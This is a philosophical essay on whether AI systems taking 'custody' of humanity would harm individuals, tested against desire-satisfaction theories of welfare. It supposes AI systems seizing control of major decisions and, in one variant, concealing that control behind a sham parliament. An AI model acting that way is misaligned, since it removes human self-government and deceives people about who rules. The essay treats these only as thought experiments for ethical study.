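Another test is to ask what would compensate her for the loss. A father who wanted the award for his own sake might cheer up if he won a prize himself. If Mara was offered a better workshop to make up for losing custody and felt that this missed the point, she probably wanted custody for the sake of someone or something else. This test can mislead, because a widow would reject a new workshop as compensation for her husband's death, even though she certainly wanted him alive partly for her own sake.

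None of these tests could distinguish a wish with 2 own-sake units from one with 4, but together they might separate someone who wants human control mainly for herself from someone who hardly wants it for herself. Most people who care about human control are probably closer to the second, because the reasons they usually give concern other people or what is right.

### Can humanity be like family?

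According to Barrett, people in close relationships come to want each other's lives to go well for their own sake as well as the other person's. This explains why a child's illness can make the parent's life go worse too. He thinks that in rare cases we might form such a desire about a stranger who had a great effect on us and felt like a kindred spirit.

Humanity has had more effect on Mara than any stranger could. Other people invented the violin, worked out how to varnish it, and wrote the music her customers play. People also feel about large groups somewhat as they feel about family. Someone may be ashamed of a massacre his countrymen carried out before he was born, but not of one in a country he has no connection with. If Mara finds custody humiliating, not just regrettable, she probably minds it partly for her own sake.

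On the other hand, Mara's relationship with humanity goes only one way. Most people have never heard of her, and she can't argue with humanity as a whole or ask it for advice. A parent with a sick child loses sleep, company and summer plans. Barrett's theory requires only that the parent want, for the parent's own sake, the child to be well, but these other losses make it much easier to believe that the parent is worse off.

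Closeness also usually makes us want other people to do well, whereas Mara wants humanity to govern itself, and humanity may be doing very well under custody. A better comparison is a woman whose formidable mother can no longer manage her own affairs and moves into an excellent care home. The mother is content there. Her daughter is glad, but she minds, partly for her own sake, that her mother no longer decides anything. The daughter seems to have lost something. Part of the loss is the arguments they used to have, but that may not be all of it.

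If Mara felt about humanity as this woman feels about her mother, she could want human control for her own sake. Such feelings about a species are probably uncommon, and saying "we" about humanity is not enough to show that someone has them.

### What should a friend want for Mara?

Barrett acknowledges that Darwall proposed a similar theory before him. But Barrett defines Mara's good as what she does want for her own sake, while Darwall's rational care theory defines it as what anyone who cares about her should want for her, for her sake. Mara can be one of those people, but she has no special authority.

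The difference is clearest in someone who doesn't care about himself. Darwall describes a depressed man who stays in bed and agrees that going out with friends would be better for him, but can't see why that matters, because he thinks he isn't worth caring for. On the rational care theory, going out would still be good for him because a friend would rightly want it for him. Barrett's theory implies that if the man wants nothing for his own sake, nothing is good or bad for him. A defender could say that few depressed people are quite like this, since even the most wretched usually want their pain to stop for their own sake. But on Barrett's theory, the less someone cares about himself, the less he can be harmed, which seems the wrong result for people who most need looking after.

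Darwall's theory is about what it means for something to be good for a person, so it does not by itself determine whether custody is bad for Mara. Two friends could agree on every other fact about her and still disagree about that. Darwall's example is a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who know all this might disagree about whether the illusion is good for him, and in Darwall's view they are disagreeing about whether to want it for him, for his sake. For Barrett, a fact about the novelist's own desires would settle their disagreement.

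According to *Self-Interest and Self-Concern*, it must make sense for someone who cares about Mara to want a thing for her own sake; it is not enough that a friend happens to want it for her. Darwall thinks the best life for someone consists largely of activities, such as listening closely to beautiful music or raising children, in which she appreciates things of real worth. *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006) groups this view with others descended from Aristotle, on which a good life need not consist in getting what one wants. Mara's mornings with her violins fit Darwall's view very well. A friend who shared it might be sorry that she could no longer take part in self-government, if she had valued doing so, but would not count her frustrated wish as a further loss.

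Darwall can also explain why custody might seem to slight Mara even if it does not harm her. He distinguishes caring for a person, which means attending to what is good for her, from respecting her, which means attending to what she herself values. When a toddler refuses broccoli, his parents need to treat the refusal only as evidence of what is good for him. Once he has grown up, his wishes matter in themselves, and parents who still considered only his good would fail to respect him. AI systems that looked after humanity without treating its wishes as mattering in themselves would be like those parents. Mara could reasonably resent this without thinking her life was going any worse.

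### Is the theory too easy?

Barrett expects people to suspect a trick because his solution is so simple. They might think he invented targets only to exclude awkward desires, which would make the theory ad hoc. Barrett answers that we need targets anyway to make sense of the daughter's accusation, which has nothing to do with the scope problem. This is a good answer because long before anyone proposed a desire theory of welfare, parents and children argued about whose sake things were done for.

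Another complaint is that Barrett's theory is incomplete until he explains what it is to want something for someone's sake. A version of Overvold's rule would not work as a definition. Under that rule, you want something for a person's sake if it could not be the case without him, so wanting a man to do his duty would always be wanting it for his sake, and often it isn't. Barrett doubts that any definition will work. He thinks having a target is a basic feature of desires, as many philosophers think strength is. If someone does find a good definition, Barrett can add it to his theory.

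The comparison with strength is less reassuring than it looks. Economists can estimate how strongly someone wants a thing from the gambles she would accept to get it, without any view about what is good for her. The evidence about targets is much rougher. With a wish like Mara's, people may first decide whether custody harms her and then describe her wish as being for her own sake, or not, to match. This doesn't show that targets are unreal, but the theory will often help least in the cases people disagree about most.

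The most serious objection to the theory is that it is circular. If wanting something for your own sake meant wanting something that is good for you, the theory would explain what is good for you in terms of what is good for you. But Barrett says that a desire's target is a psychological fact, and that people can want things for someone's sake that are not good for that person. For example, Mara could want human control for her grandchildren's sake when they have no interest in it, and on his theory its loss would not harm them.

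A subtler version of the circularity charge is that wanting something for someone's sake means wanting it while thinking of it as good for her. Barrett replies that even this would not be strictly circular. A theory that defined wrong acts as those most people believe to be wrong might be a bad theory, but it would rely on beliefs about wrongness, not on wrongness itself. He admits that such an account might still seem to explain little, so he also argues that people can want something for someone's sake without thinking it good for her. A parent might say to a grown child living a life of villainy, "You are very well off, but I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." Similarly, if a friend is campaigning for a local law to help poorer neighbours, Barrett might want her to succeed, for her sake. He might want this even though he thinks the law is pointless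 and that, because she doesn't want it for her own sake, passing it would not improve her welfare.

(Darwall faces a similar charge, which Connie Rosati has pressed, because caring about someone seems to involve wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that he does not need to define care at all. It is a real psychological state that we can recognise by its effects, and we explain people's wish for a friend's good by saying that they care about the friend, never the other way round. Still, it is hard to imagine someone who cared deeply about Mara and had no wish at all for her life to go well.)

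Barrett's examples answer the charge of circularity, but they raise another difficulty. If a parent can want a child to be good for the child's sake, even at a cost to the child's welfare, the child can surely want the same for herself and say, "I want to be a good person for my own sake, even if it makes me worse off." Barrett's theory implies that she is partly mistaken, because becoming good would make her better off in one respect. Perhaps she is, since people can be wrong about what welfare consists in. But we seem able to want many things besides welfare for someone's sake, including virtue, dignity and a meaningful life. If so, Mara might sincerely want human control for her own sake, because she wants the dignity of belonging to a free people, and it would not follow that losing it lowers her welfare.

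The campaigning friend is also a problem for the rough test of asking what a friend would regret about custody for Mara's sake alone. A friend might regret for Mara's sake that humanity lost control, simply because Mara cared so much about it, and still think her life was going just as well.

### A stranger who recovers for your sake

Suppose you meet a sick man on a train and come to want him to recover for *your* sake. Barrett's theory implies that you are better off if he recovers, which may seem as hard to believe as it was in Parfit's version.

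Barrett replies that if you felt close enough to the man to make the desire realistic, the benefit is no longer hard to believe. If we insist that you felt no such connection, he thinks the desire is as pointless as wanting to spend all day counting blades of grass or to have exactly 92 friends. He treats pointless desires as a separate problem that every desire theory has to deal with. He admits that his intuitions about this version of the case are "rather indecisive".

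The first part is persuasive, at least when the feeling is strong and lasting. The second is less so, because wanting a sick man to recover is not pointless. Counting blades of grass is a waste of time whoever you do it for, but the desire for his recovery is odd only in its target. To call it pointless, we need some idea of which things it makes sense for a person to want for her own sake. That is close to the question Darwall asks, and Barrett's theory was attractive partly because it seemed to let us answer questions about welfare without answering that one.

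The usual ways of dealing with pointless desires don't avoid this difficulty. Even if you were fully informed, you might still want the man to recover for your own sake. If we count only desires that a person can justify with reasons, you would have to justify wanting his recovery for your own sake, since there are plenty of reasons to want it for his. If we distrust our intuitions about people with such strange desires, we should also stop being confident that the recovery does you no good. The man who wants, for his own sake, the number of atoms to be prime raises the same difficulty.

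Mara's wish may be less natural than a parent's but less strange than these. If she reports wanting human control for her own sake, with a strength of 9, but can't say what it has to do with her, her wish is as puzzling as the one about the man on the train. It would be easy to understand why she wanted it partly for her own sake if she had campaigned for it for thirty years.

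## Does it matter how much of a person's life is built on humanity's future?

Suppose a woman of Mara's age campaigned for thirty years. In her twenties she gave up a job she liked, as a land surveyor, to work for a group that wanted a treaty reserving major decisions for humans. She wrote pamphlets, sat through committee meetings and spent most weekends driving to other towns, and her marriage ended because of it. AI custody began anyway. Mara voted while there was something to vote for, but otherwise she only hoped. The two women are now equally healthy and comfortable, and they want humanity to direct its own future equally strongly, with a strength of 9.

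On the unrestricted theory, custody makes each woman worse off by 18. On Overvold's rule, it harms neither of them insofar as they simply want humanity to direct its own future. Both results seem wrong, because the campaigner appears to have much more at stake than the other woman.

It is less clear what she has lost. She wanted humans to stay in control and she wanted her work to succeed, and custody frustrated both wishes. Suppose instead that custody never came because the hardware had a flaw nobody could fix, so humans stayed in charge, but not because of the campaign. If this luck would have been as good for her as a victory, custody itself harms her. If it would have done her no good, she is harmed only by the failure of her own efforts, and she would be just as badly off if humans had stayed in charge by luck.

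### The exile and his children

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls his version of the self-regarding restriction the Success Theory. He explains it with two stories about a father in exile who will never hear from his children again. In one, an avalanche kills one of the children. The father wanted his children's lives to go well, but on the Success Theory the death is not bad for him, because that desire was about them.

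In the other story, he had worked hard to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. But one is unemployable because of his education, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief, all partly because of their father's mistakes. This is bad for the father even though he never learns of it, because he badly wanted to be a successful parent and was not one.

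Mara resembles the father in the avalanche story. She wanted something for humanity, and events she had no part in prevented it. The campaigner is closer to the father who tried and failed, but the comparison is imperfect. A man whose child dies in an avalanche may still have been a successful parent, because he may have brought the child up very well. Whether a campaigner can succeed when her cause loses depends on what she was trying to do. If she wanted to argue honestly and organise well, she may have done both despite custody. If she wanted to win, she failed. But she would also have failed if humans had stayed in charge only because of faulty hardware, since her efforts would not have kept them there. On the Success Theory, then, the failure of her efforts harms her, but custody itself does not.

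Parfit also answers the rewording problem. The exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well, which sounds like a desire about himself. Parfit denies that it is one and compares it to what philosophers call a Cambridge change. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius.

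Mara's wish to live as a member of a self-governing humanity falls somewhere between the case of the cheek and the case of Confucius. Losing her vote changed her life, but most of the change happened outside it. On the Success Theory, Mara's loss could therefore be small, while the campaigner's loss includes most of her working life.

The gap widens on the version of the theory that Parfit prefers, which judges a life by what the person wants for it as a whole. He supports this version with an example in which someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives neither pleasure nor pain. Every morning you would wake with an intense desire for an injection, and you would always have one to hand. If we judged lives by adding up satisfied desires, the addiction would benefit you enormously, which Parfit finds implausible.

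A theory of this kind is concerned with which life the campaigner would prefer to have led, not with how reliably custody satisfies her wishes for a warm house and a good lunch. She would surely choose the life in which the treaty held. Mara might also say that she would prefer to have lived under human control, but her own life, as distinct from the world around it, would have been almost the same.

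Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, thinks the Success Theory excludes too much, and again uses the example of the sports fan. He adds that no hedonist would refuse to count the fan's pleasure at his team's victory because the victory was not about him. It is hard to see why a desire theorist should refuse to count his desire for it. If that is right, Mara could lose something the way a fan does when his team loses, without having taken part. The comparison supports her case less than it might, because a devoted fan spends time reading about the team, arguing about it and planning his Saturdays around it, and Mara does nothing like that for human self-government.

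### What has to enter a life

James Griffin suggests that only a person's central aims count. On that view, the devoted fan's hopes would count. The idea behind it is that what counts must be part of a person's life in some fuller way than being something she hopes for.

By that standard, human self-government plainly entered the campaigner's life, since she chose her work, her town and most of her friends because of it, but it hardly entered Mara's. Griffin's suggestion also differs from Parfit's about the faulty hardware. Parents can benefit when their children prosper, even if the children owe their success to a good teacher. Likewise, the campaigner could benefit from human self-government that she did nothing to secure, so on this view custody itself harms her.

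"Entering" a life is hard to define. If thinking about something constantly is enough, then the number of atoms in the universe has entered the life of a man who lies awake wondering whether it is prime. Requiring a person to act on the desire would exclude him, but it would also exclude a mother who is too ill to do anything for her children except worry about them.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that success in our rational aims contributes to our welfare. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, reports two of Scanlon's conditions: the person must have done something to pursue the aim, and an achievement contributes significantly only if it has played a significant part in shaping her life and activities. The campaigner meets both conditions, but Mara fails the first because she has done nothing to pursue the aim.

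The aim must also be rational, and someone might doubt that the campaigner's was, because she spent thirty years trying to prevent something that turned out to be comfortable. But she could not have known how kind the custodians would be, and if she thought self-government worth having for its own sake, their kindness does not show that she was wrong. To decide whether her aim was rational, we would have to decide whether human self-government is worth pursuing when the alternative is pleasant. Desire theories appealed to many people because they seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

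Keller (2004) avoids the question by dropping the requirement. He argues that achieving any goal, even a crazy or irrational one, makes your life better in one respect, though he concedes that if your goal were to eat a bowlful of gravel, you would be better off overall not achieving it. On his view, we can measure what the campaigner stood to gain without deciding whether her cause was good.

### Thirty years of work

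Portmore distinguishes an achievement from a windfall. Someone who founds a company to get rich, goes bankrupt, and then inherits millions has the wealth he wanted but has not achieved it. Likewise, if faulty hardware rather than the campaign had kept humans in charge, the campaigner would have missed any value achievement has of its own.

Keller holds that the benefit of achieving a goal grows with the amount of productive effort a person puts into it, meaning effort that actually helped to bring it about. A successful campaign would therefore have benefited the campaigner a great deal. Under custody none of her effort was productive, so she, like Mara, gains nothing from achievement. She has lost a large possible benefit, but Keller's principle concerns only what success adds to a life, so it does not show that thirty years of failed work left her worse off than if she had never tried.

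Portmore agrees that people have more at stake in goals they have invested in, and gives an example. Abe, Bert and Carl want the same thing equally badly. Abe has good reason to believe that he can get it only by pressing a button on his TV remote once this evening. Bert has good reason to believe that he must press a button for at least an hour a day for a year. Carl is like Bert, except that his button is twice as stiff and gives him twice as many minor aches. If all three succeed, Portmore thinks Carl gains the most and Abe the least.

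He denies, however, that effort is the right measure of investment. Suppose you are choosing between the complete works of Hemingway and those of Tolstoy, and both are equally long and equally rewarding. Hemingway's fill more volumes, so reading them would take more trips to the library. On Keller's principle, that extra effort would be a reason to think reading Hemingway was better for you, which is hard to believe.

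Portmore proposes measuring investment by what a person gives up. He compares two Olympic athletes who train equally hard. Fred loves training and is content to be alone, while Greg dislikes it and hates being away from his wife and children. If neither wins a medal, Greg has lost more, because he gave up his family life for nothing. Portmore concludes that it is good for a person, in itself, when her sacrifices are not in vain. Success can reduce or cancel the badness of a sacrifice, but it can never make the sacrifice better than not having had to make it.

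Suppose that campaigning made our campaigner's life worse by 40 units (an invented number) through lost work, lost evenings and a lost marriage. If the campaign had kept humans in charge, and she had thought the result worth what she gave up, that loss could have shrunk to nothing. Under custody it remains 40. The size of this loss depends on what she gave up, and isn't limited by how strongly she wanted human control. Mara gave up nothing, so she has no such loss.

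Whether the campaigner's sacrifices were in vain depends on what she was willing to make them for. Portmore describes a scientist, Dr Smith, who neglects her family for years to work on Alzheimer's disease and finds a cure. She has a heart attack on her way to publish it, and a stranger who objects to her methods destroys her records. Her sacrifices were in vain despite the discovery, because she would not have given up so much for a cure that nobody received. In another of his examples, Dave works a second job to pay for his daughter's education, but she dies just before starting college. He spends the money on a more comfortable retirement for himself and his wife. If he would have worked the extra hours for that, his sacrifice had some point.

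The campaigner could be in either position. Perhaps her treaty failed to keep humans in charge, but pressure from the campaign made AI systems leave people's private lives alone, so nobody tells Mara whom to live with. If the campaigner would have given up surveying and her marriage for that, custody has harmed her much less than it seemed. If she would have thought the trade a bad one, the success comforts her no more than the discovery comforted Dr Smith.

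Two lives with the same hardships may not go equally well if the hardships accomplished something in only one of them. One might object that her thirty years are gone whether the campaign won or lost, so the outcome cannot change how much she gave up. That is a good reason not to continue a hopeless project just because of the effort already put into it, but a weaker reason to think the two lives go equally well.

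A more serious limitation is that Portmore's account of sacrifice leaves out people like Fred. A campaigner who enjoyed every meeting and never wanted another career made no sacrifice for victory to redeem, yet her life's work has failed too. Portmore can allow that victory would have benefited her in some other way, but then sacrifice cannot fully explain why devoted people have so much to lose.

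### A matter of degree

All these views try to separate the desires that matter to a person's welfare from those that do not. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, thinks this is why nobody has solved the scope problem. Any theory has to explain why some satisfied desires benefit us more than others. He argues that if we could find the right scale for measuring that benefit, the irrelevant desires would be the ones that score zero.

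He proposes two scales, and which one applies depends on what you believe. If you favour something but do not believe it is the case, he calls your attitude a desire. Its relevance depends on your conative commitment, which is how much you are doing, or have resolved to do, to bring it about. If you favour something and believe it is already the case, he calls your attitude taking pleasure. Its relevance depends on its hedonic tone, which is roughly how good it feels to think about the thing. Either way, you benefit only if the thing really is the case.

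Von Kriegstein illustrates the scales with five versions of Parfit's stranger. The last column gives a counterpart for each in a world where humans keep control.

| What you do and feel | How much the stranger's recovery benefits you | Counterpart if humans keep control |
|---|---|---|
| You never think of him again | Not at all | A man who once wished for human control and forgot about it |
| You read of his recovery and are mildly pleased | Somewhat | Mara |
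| You secretly help to pay for his treatment, and never learn that he recovered | Somewhat | Someone who gave the campaign money once and died soon afterwards |
| You start a research foundation and devote most of your time to it, and never learn that he recovered | More | The campaigner, if she died before the outcome |
| You start the foundation, learn of his recovery and are elated | Very much | The campaigner, if she lived to see it |

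The scales do not measure how much someone wants a thing overall. Von Kriegstein says that Germany's victory in the 2014 football World Cup gives him more pleasure than the rise in life expectancy over the past century, although he would choose longer lives over the victory without hesitation. Mara's wish could likewise be strong and have almost no bearing on her welfare. The enthusiast who wants the number of atoms to be prime scores zero, however strong his desire, because he can do nothing about it and will never find out.

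Suppose human control would have been worth 1 to Mara, who would have taken mild pleasure in knowing about it, and 9 to the campaigner. Custody then deprives Mara of 1 and the campaigner of 9. If a project's failure is as bad for a person as its success would have been good, the campaigner's loss rises to 18, while Mara, who had no project, still loses 1. Von Kriegstein says little about harms, so this last step extends his view.

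He also thinks it doesn't matter whether the campaigner's own work kept humans in charge. In his view, commitment matters because it makes the cause part of who she is, and he says that getting what she is committed to benefits her even if it happens independently of anything she did. The faulty hardware would therefore have been good for her. He agrees with Griffin here and disagrees with Keller and Portmore.

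Von Kriegstein's proposal is less convincing about people who could not act. He considers someone whose friend has an incurable disease and who plans to buy jeans next week. She can do nothing for her friend, so she counts as more committed to buying the jeans than to her friend's recovery. He replies that she is also deeply unhappy about the illness, which greatly reduces her welfare. Adding what she would have done if she could have helped would count the same concern twice.

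That may be enough for the friend, but it does not help us with custody, because we are asking about harm apart from distress. Imagine a bedridden woman who would have given thirty years to the campaign if she could have left her room. She followed it from her bed, and when it failed she took a pill that ended her grief. On von Kriegstein's scales, her commitment was zero or very low, because she had nothing to do for the campaign and no prospect of doing anything, and she now feels no displeasure either. The scales therefore imply that losing human control is scarcely worse for her than for Mara, but it is hard to believe that her illness protected her from harm.

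### Which projects need humanity in charge?

Custody might also harm people by making what they do less worthwhile. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) contains the best-known argument that the worth of our activities depends on humanity's future. The afterlife in his title is the life of other people after we have died.

Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He predicts that the news would sadden you and also make some kinds of work seem less worth doing. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that was decades away would probably see little reason to continue, and so would an engineer trying to make buildings safer in earthquakes. Scheffler suspects that many novelists and scholars would also lose heart, although their work has no such practical goal.

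Since the asteroid would also kill people you love, Scheffler adds a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for 25 years. Nobody dies early in this scenario. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, but that is already true of us, and we normally accept it without despair. Scheffler thinks we would still find the infertile world desolate. If so, the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some ways, than our own survival.

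If he is right, we can explain how humanity's future affects a person's welfare without appealing to remote desires. A researcher whose work has become pointless has lost something in her own daily life. But under custody people are still being born, so we have to ask which projects need humans to be in charge as well as alive.

Mara repairs violins that people will play long after she is dead, and her work depends on nothing else about the future, including who controls it. A forester who plants oaks that will take two centuries to mature is less secure, because AI systems decide what becomes of the land, though they might protect the wood better than a series of elected governments would. Drafting constitutions, running for parliament and campaigning for a treaty on human control all lose their point, because humans no longer make the decisions that such work was meant to influence.

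Cancer research is harder to classify. If AI systems find cures much faster than people can, a human researcher may feel that her work is pointless. But she would feel the same if humans governed the world and used the AI systems for research. The only difference under custody is that humans would no longer choose which diseases to study. People who dread custody because it would leave them with nothing useful to do may be dreading this redundancy, which human control would not by itself prevent.

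Scheffler's argument therefore implies that the campaigner suffers a further loss and that Mara suffers very little further loss. The campaigner knows how to run a meeting and win over a hostile audience, but nothing important now depends on either skill. She wants to spend her days on work that matters, and almost any desire theory would count that desire as relevant to her well-being, because it is about her own life. This harm may not last, since she could go back to surveying, or teach, and come to find that work as absorbing as the campaign was.

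Philosophers have questioned Scheffler's predictions. In comments published with his lectures, Harry Frankfurt replied that we value many things for themselves, such as music and friendship, and that these would still matter to people who knew they were the last. Susan Wolf suggested that people might recover from the shock and find good reason to comfort and look after one another. Another question is why the date of extinction should matter. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The audience laughs, although he is right that everything will end. If distant extinction does not make homework pointless, we need an explanation of why extinction next century would make a novel pointless.

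Even accurate predictions about how people would feel might not show that their activities had lost their value, because grief often makes worthwhile things seem worthless. And even if people did lose heart in an infertile world, they might not under custody. Poland had no independent state between 1795 and 1918, yet Poles still wrote some of their best-loved poetry and music in those years. The comparison is imperfect, because the hope of independence sustained many of them and custody rules that hope out. But it suggests that a people can lose control of its affairs without finding most of its activities pointless.

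### Work that humanity has not finished

*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) criticises Scheffler on different grounds, which bear more directly on human control of the future. Scheffler argues that we mind the prospect of extinction largely because we are attached to a human way of life and want what we value to continue. Knutzen objects that this explanation, which is central to Scheffler's account, appeals only to preservation and so gives us no reason to mind if human culture stopped developing forever.

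Good custodians could keep every orchestra playing and every language in use, and human culture might be safer with them than it ever was with us. If preservation were all that mattered, we would have strong reasons to fear extinction but hardly any to regret losing control to good custodians.

Knutzen thinks extinction would also be bad because humanity has started important things and not finished them. He means projects with a goal that people can make progress towards. Science is his main example, since it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, so it can continue but cannot be completed. The goal must also be worth reaching, since having started up a mountain does not by itself give a climber a reason to finish.

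Whether custody leaves science unfinished depends on how we describe the goal. If the goal is for anyone, human or AI, to understand nature, AI systems may reach it sooner than we would have. If the goal is for humans to understand nature, much depends on how well AI systems can explain what they find. If the goal is for humans to work it out for themselves, capable AI scientists threaten it whether or not humans keep control.

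Self-government is a better example of something that only custody would cut short. Over the past few centuries people have abolished most hereditary rule, extended the vote to women and the poor, and made a hesitant start on settling disputes between countries by law. Knutzen mentions a just global community as one of humanity's possible goals. He thinks moral goals like this give us a reason to make the human story just if it continues, but no reason to keep it going. Under custody it does continue, so this restriction doesn't rule the goal out. Kind custodians could distribute food and housing justly, but they could not complete the project of humans learning to govern themselves, because humans would have to do the governing.

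People can share in such a project without living to see it end. Knutzen imagines a relay race lasting several lifetimes. When a team wins, the victory belongs to all its runners, including those who died long before the finish. The campaigner worked for thirty years, and if humanity had one day learned to govern itself well, she would have shared in that success even if her own treaty had failed. Because humanity has no realistic way back from custody, there will be no such success for her to share. Mara also hoped humanity would succeed, but she contributed only by voting.

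However, Knutzen does not argue that unfinished business makes anyone worse off. He thinks it matters because it affects how meaningful the future is, and that one future can be more meaningful than another even if the people in both are equally well off. He also thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution to humanity's achievements. On this view, Mara can reasonably regret that custody ended something important before it was finished, without believing that her own life is going worse. The campaigner can regret it for the same reason, and she also has her own thirty years to regret.

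## Must the person know of the loss, be alive for it and still care?

The campaigner regrets her thirty years because she knows how they ended. AI systems capable of running a civilisation could presumably have let her think that the treaty held, and she would have died proud of it. Knowing which desires count isn't enough to decide whether that would have spared her a harm or only a regret. Someone could agree that her wish for human control counts in full and still think that the loss of control harms her only if she knows of it, only if it happens in her lifetime, or only while she still has the wish.

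Mara has met all three conditions so far. In each of these variants of custody, at least one of them fails:

- Concealed custody: AI systems make every large decision, but people believe that humans still govern.
- Later custody: humans govern for as long as Mara lives, and lose control after her death.
- Faded desire: Mara knows about custody, but after years of comfort she stops caring who governs.
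- No such desire: a woman born under custody has never wanted humans to govern.

Assume throughout that a wish for human control is the kind of desire that counts.

### A parliament for show

Under concealed custody, people still vote and ministers still argue on television, but the AI systems have already decided every important outcome. Mara believes humans are in charge, and her days feel the same as they would if she were right.

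The classic case of unnoticed harm is the deceived businessman. According to Heathwood's *Posthumous Harm* (2025), Kagan based him on a betrayed man in Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel points out that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be hard to explain why the discovery hurts.

Anyone who still thinks that nothing can benefit or harm a person without changing her experience must say that concealed custody doesn't harm Mara, and that Judy wasn't harmed when her institution collapsed without her noticing, a month before she died. As Lukas retells Feinberg's story, Judy built the institution partly for the good it would do and partly for her own glory, so she loses both a cause and a reputation. The campaigner would be very like Judy if custody were concealed from her, but Mara is more like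 a stranger who had wished Judy's institution well. Judy and the businessman, like the person in Nozick's tank, lose something of their own without noticing, so their stories are weaker evidence about Mara.

Concealed custody can also harm Mara by deceiving her. Parfit observes that if he strongly wants not to be deceived, the Success Theory implies that being deceived is worse for him, even if he never finds out. Suppose Mara wants, with a strength of 3, not to be deceived about who governs. Open custody satisfies that desire and concealed custody frustrates it, so the concealment leaves her 6 worse off. This desire is about her own life, so it can count even on a theory that excludes her wish about humanity. Custodians who hid the truth to spare her feelings might therefore harm her more than custodians who told her.

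### Forrester's awareness requirement

Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, proposes that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is satisfied. She must consciously know both that she wants something to be so and that it is so. A false belief doesn't count, because nobody can be aware of something that isn't the case. Even a true belief isn't enough if she holds it by luck, since otherwise people could improve their lives just by being irrationally optimistic about whatever they couldn't check.

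Forrester's main reason for the requirement is that it explains the puzzling cases without any rule about what a desire must concern. Under the requirement, Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery because he never hears of it. Forrester compares him with an author under a repressive regime who gives his manuscript to a friend to smuggle abroad. The book is published to great acclaim, but the author never finds out. Its success was his own ambition, so a rule that counts only desires about one's own life would still count it. Forrester thinks that anyone who denies that Parfit benefits should deny that the author does, for the same reason.

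He also describes twins, Ann and Beth, who both want the town to refurbish their park. The town is doing so, but only Ann knows, and she seems better off than Beth. In a more extreme case, all of a man's desires are satisfied, but he believes that none of them are and is miserable every day. A desire theorist who rejects an awareness requirement apparently has to call him perfectly well off. Forrester adds that such a theorist should gladly take a dollar to forget that any of her desires had been satisfied, which would be a terrible bargain.

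Yu offers another explanation of these cases, based on hidden desires. If people usually also want to know whether they have got what they want, Ann has one more satisfied desire than Beth, and the man who thinks he has nothing has many unsatisfied ones. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner home and doesn't know he is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know anything, but it still seems no better off until it finds him. The example is less decisive than it looks, because a dog that wants its owner home presumably wants him where it can see and smell him, and it hasn't got that yet.

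Under this requirement, a loss Mara doesn't know about can still hurt her. If humans really governed, she would know it, and the satisfaction of her wish would be worth 9 to her. Under concealed custody humans don't govern, so she can't know that they do, and she loses that benefit however convinced she is that she has it. The businessman loses the benefit of being loved in the same way.

### Does an unnoticed frustration count against her?

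Forrester states his requirement for benefits, but he does not expressly say whether a frustrated desire harms a person only if she is aware of the frustration. Whether Mara's loss harms her depends on the answer. The table leaves out her wish not to be deceived. Its last row follows a view that Forrester attributes to Heathwood's earlier work, that believing you have what you want is enough to benefit you.

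| Rule | Under concealed custody | Under human control | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No awareness needed | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Awareness needed for benefits only | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Awareness needed for benefits and harms | 17 | 26 | 9 |
| Belief is enough | 26 | 26 | 0 |

Some of Forrester's examples make sense only if harm requires awareness too. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants, just as strongly, not to kiss Clark Kent. She kisses Superman in costume and later learns that he is Clark Kent. Forrester thinks she is well off at first and worse off once she knows. But if a frustrated desire harmed her just as much when she didn't notice it, she would already have been worse off during the kiss.

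Forrester's argument against Yu also needs the extension. He imagines two Parfits who each have a desire of strength 10 that the number of atoms be prime and a desire of strength 1 to know whether it is. Neither ever finds out. On Yu's theory, the Parfit whose wish comes true scores 9 and the other scores −11, and Forrester finds it implausible that either is better off. But if unnoticed frustrations counted, the second Parfit would be 10 worse off than the first even on Forrester's own theory.

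He says that a person can be badly off while believing that she is well off. This might suggest that frustrations harm people who are unaware of them, or it might mean only that she lacks the benefits she thinks she has. Requiring awareness for benefits but not for harms would be lopsided, since the death of Parfit's stranger would harm someone who had wanted the stranger to recover and never learned the outcome, but the recovery would do him no good. Requiring awareness for both is more coherent, and on that version deceived Mara loses 9.

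The drawback is that telling Mara the truth would lower her score from 17 to 8, before we count any distress. The theory would then imply, as Judy's friends believed, that hiding the news saved her from a further harm as well as from grief. But Nagel's remark about betrayal suggests that the discovery only reveals how bad things already were.

The extended rule also has a difficulty with ordinary, open custody. Forrester says that awareness involves consciousness, which is why he thinks a computer that knew things but felt nothing could not have welfare. Mara knows that AI systems govern, but while she is gluing a violin she is conscious of the glue. Read strictly, the rule would count the frustration of her wish only when she thinks about it, and under human control it would count the satisfaction just as rarely. Her loss would then be a small fraction of 18. Forrester could say that knowledge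 she can easily call to mind is enough, but then much of what contributes to her welfare would be something she isn't experiencing.

### Control lost after her death

In the next variant, Mara dies at eighty with humans still in charge, and AI custody begins twenty years later. Suppose 3 of the 9 units in her wish concerned her lifetime and 6 the time after her death.

The philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued that events after a person's death can harm her. Heathwood sets out the most important argument for their view. If a man's friends can harm him without his ever feeling it, then feeling nothing does not rule out harm to the dead. A desire theory can explain such harm simply, as the frustration of a desire. In Heathwood's example, Zed wants to be cremated but is buried. His desire is frustrated, just as it would have been if he had lived to see someone ignore it.

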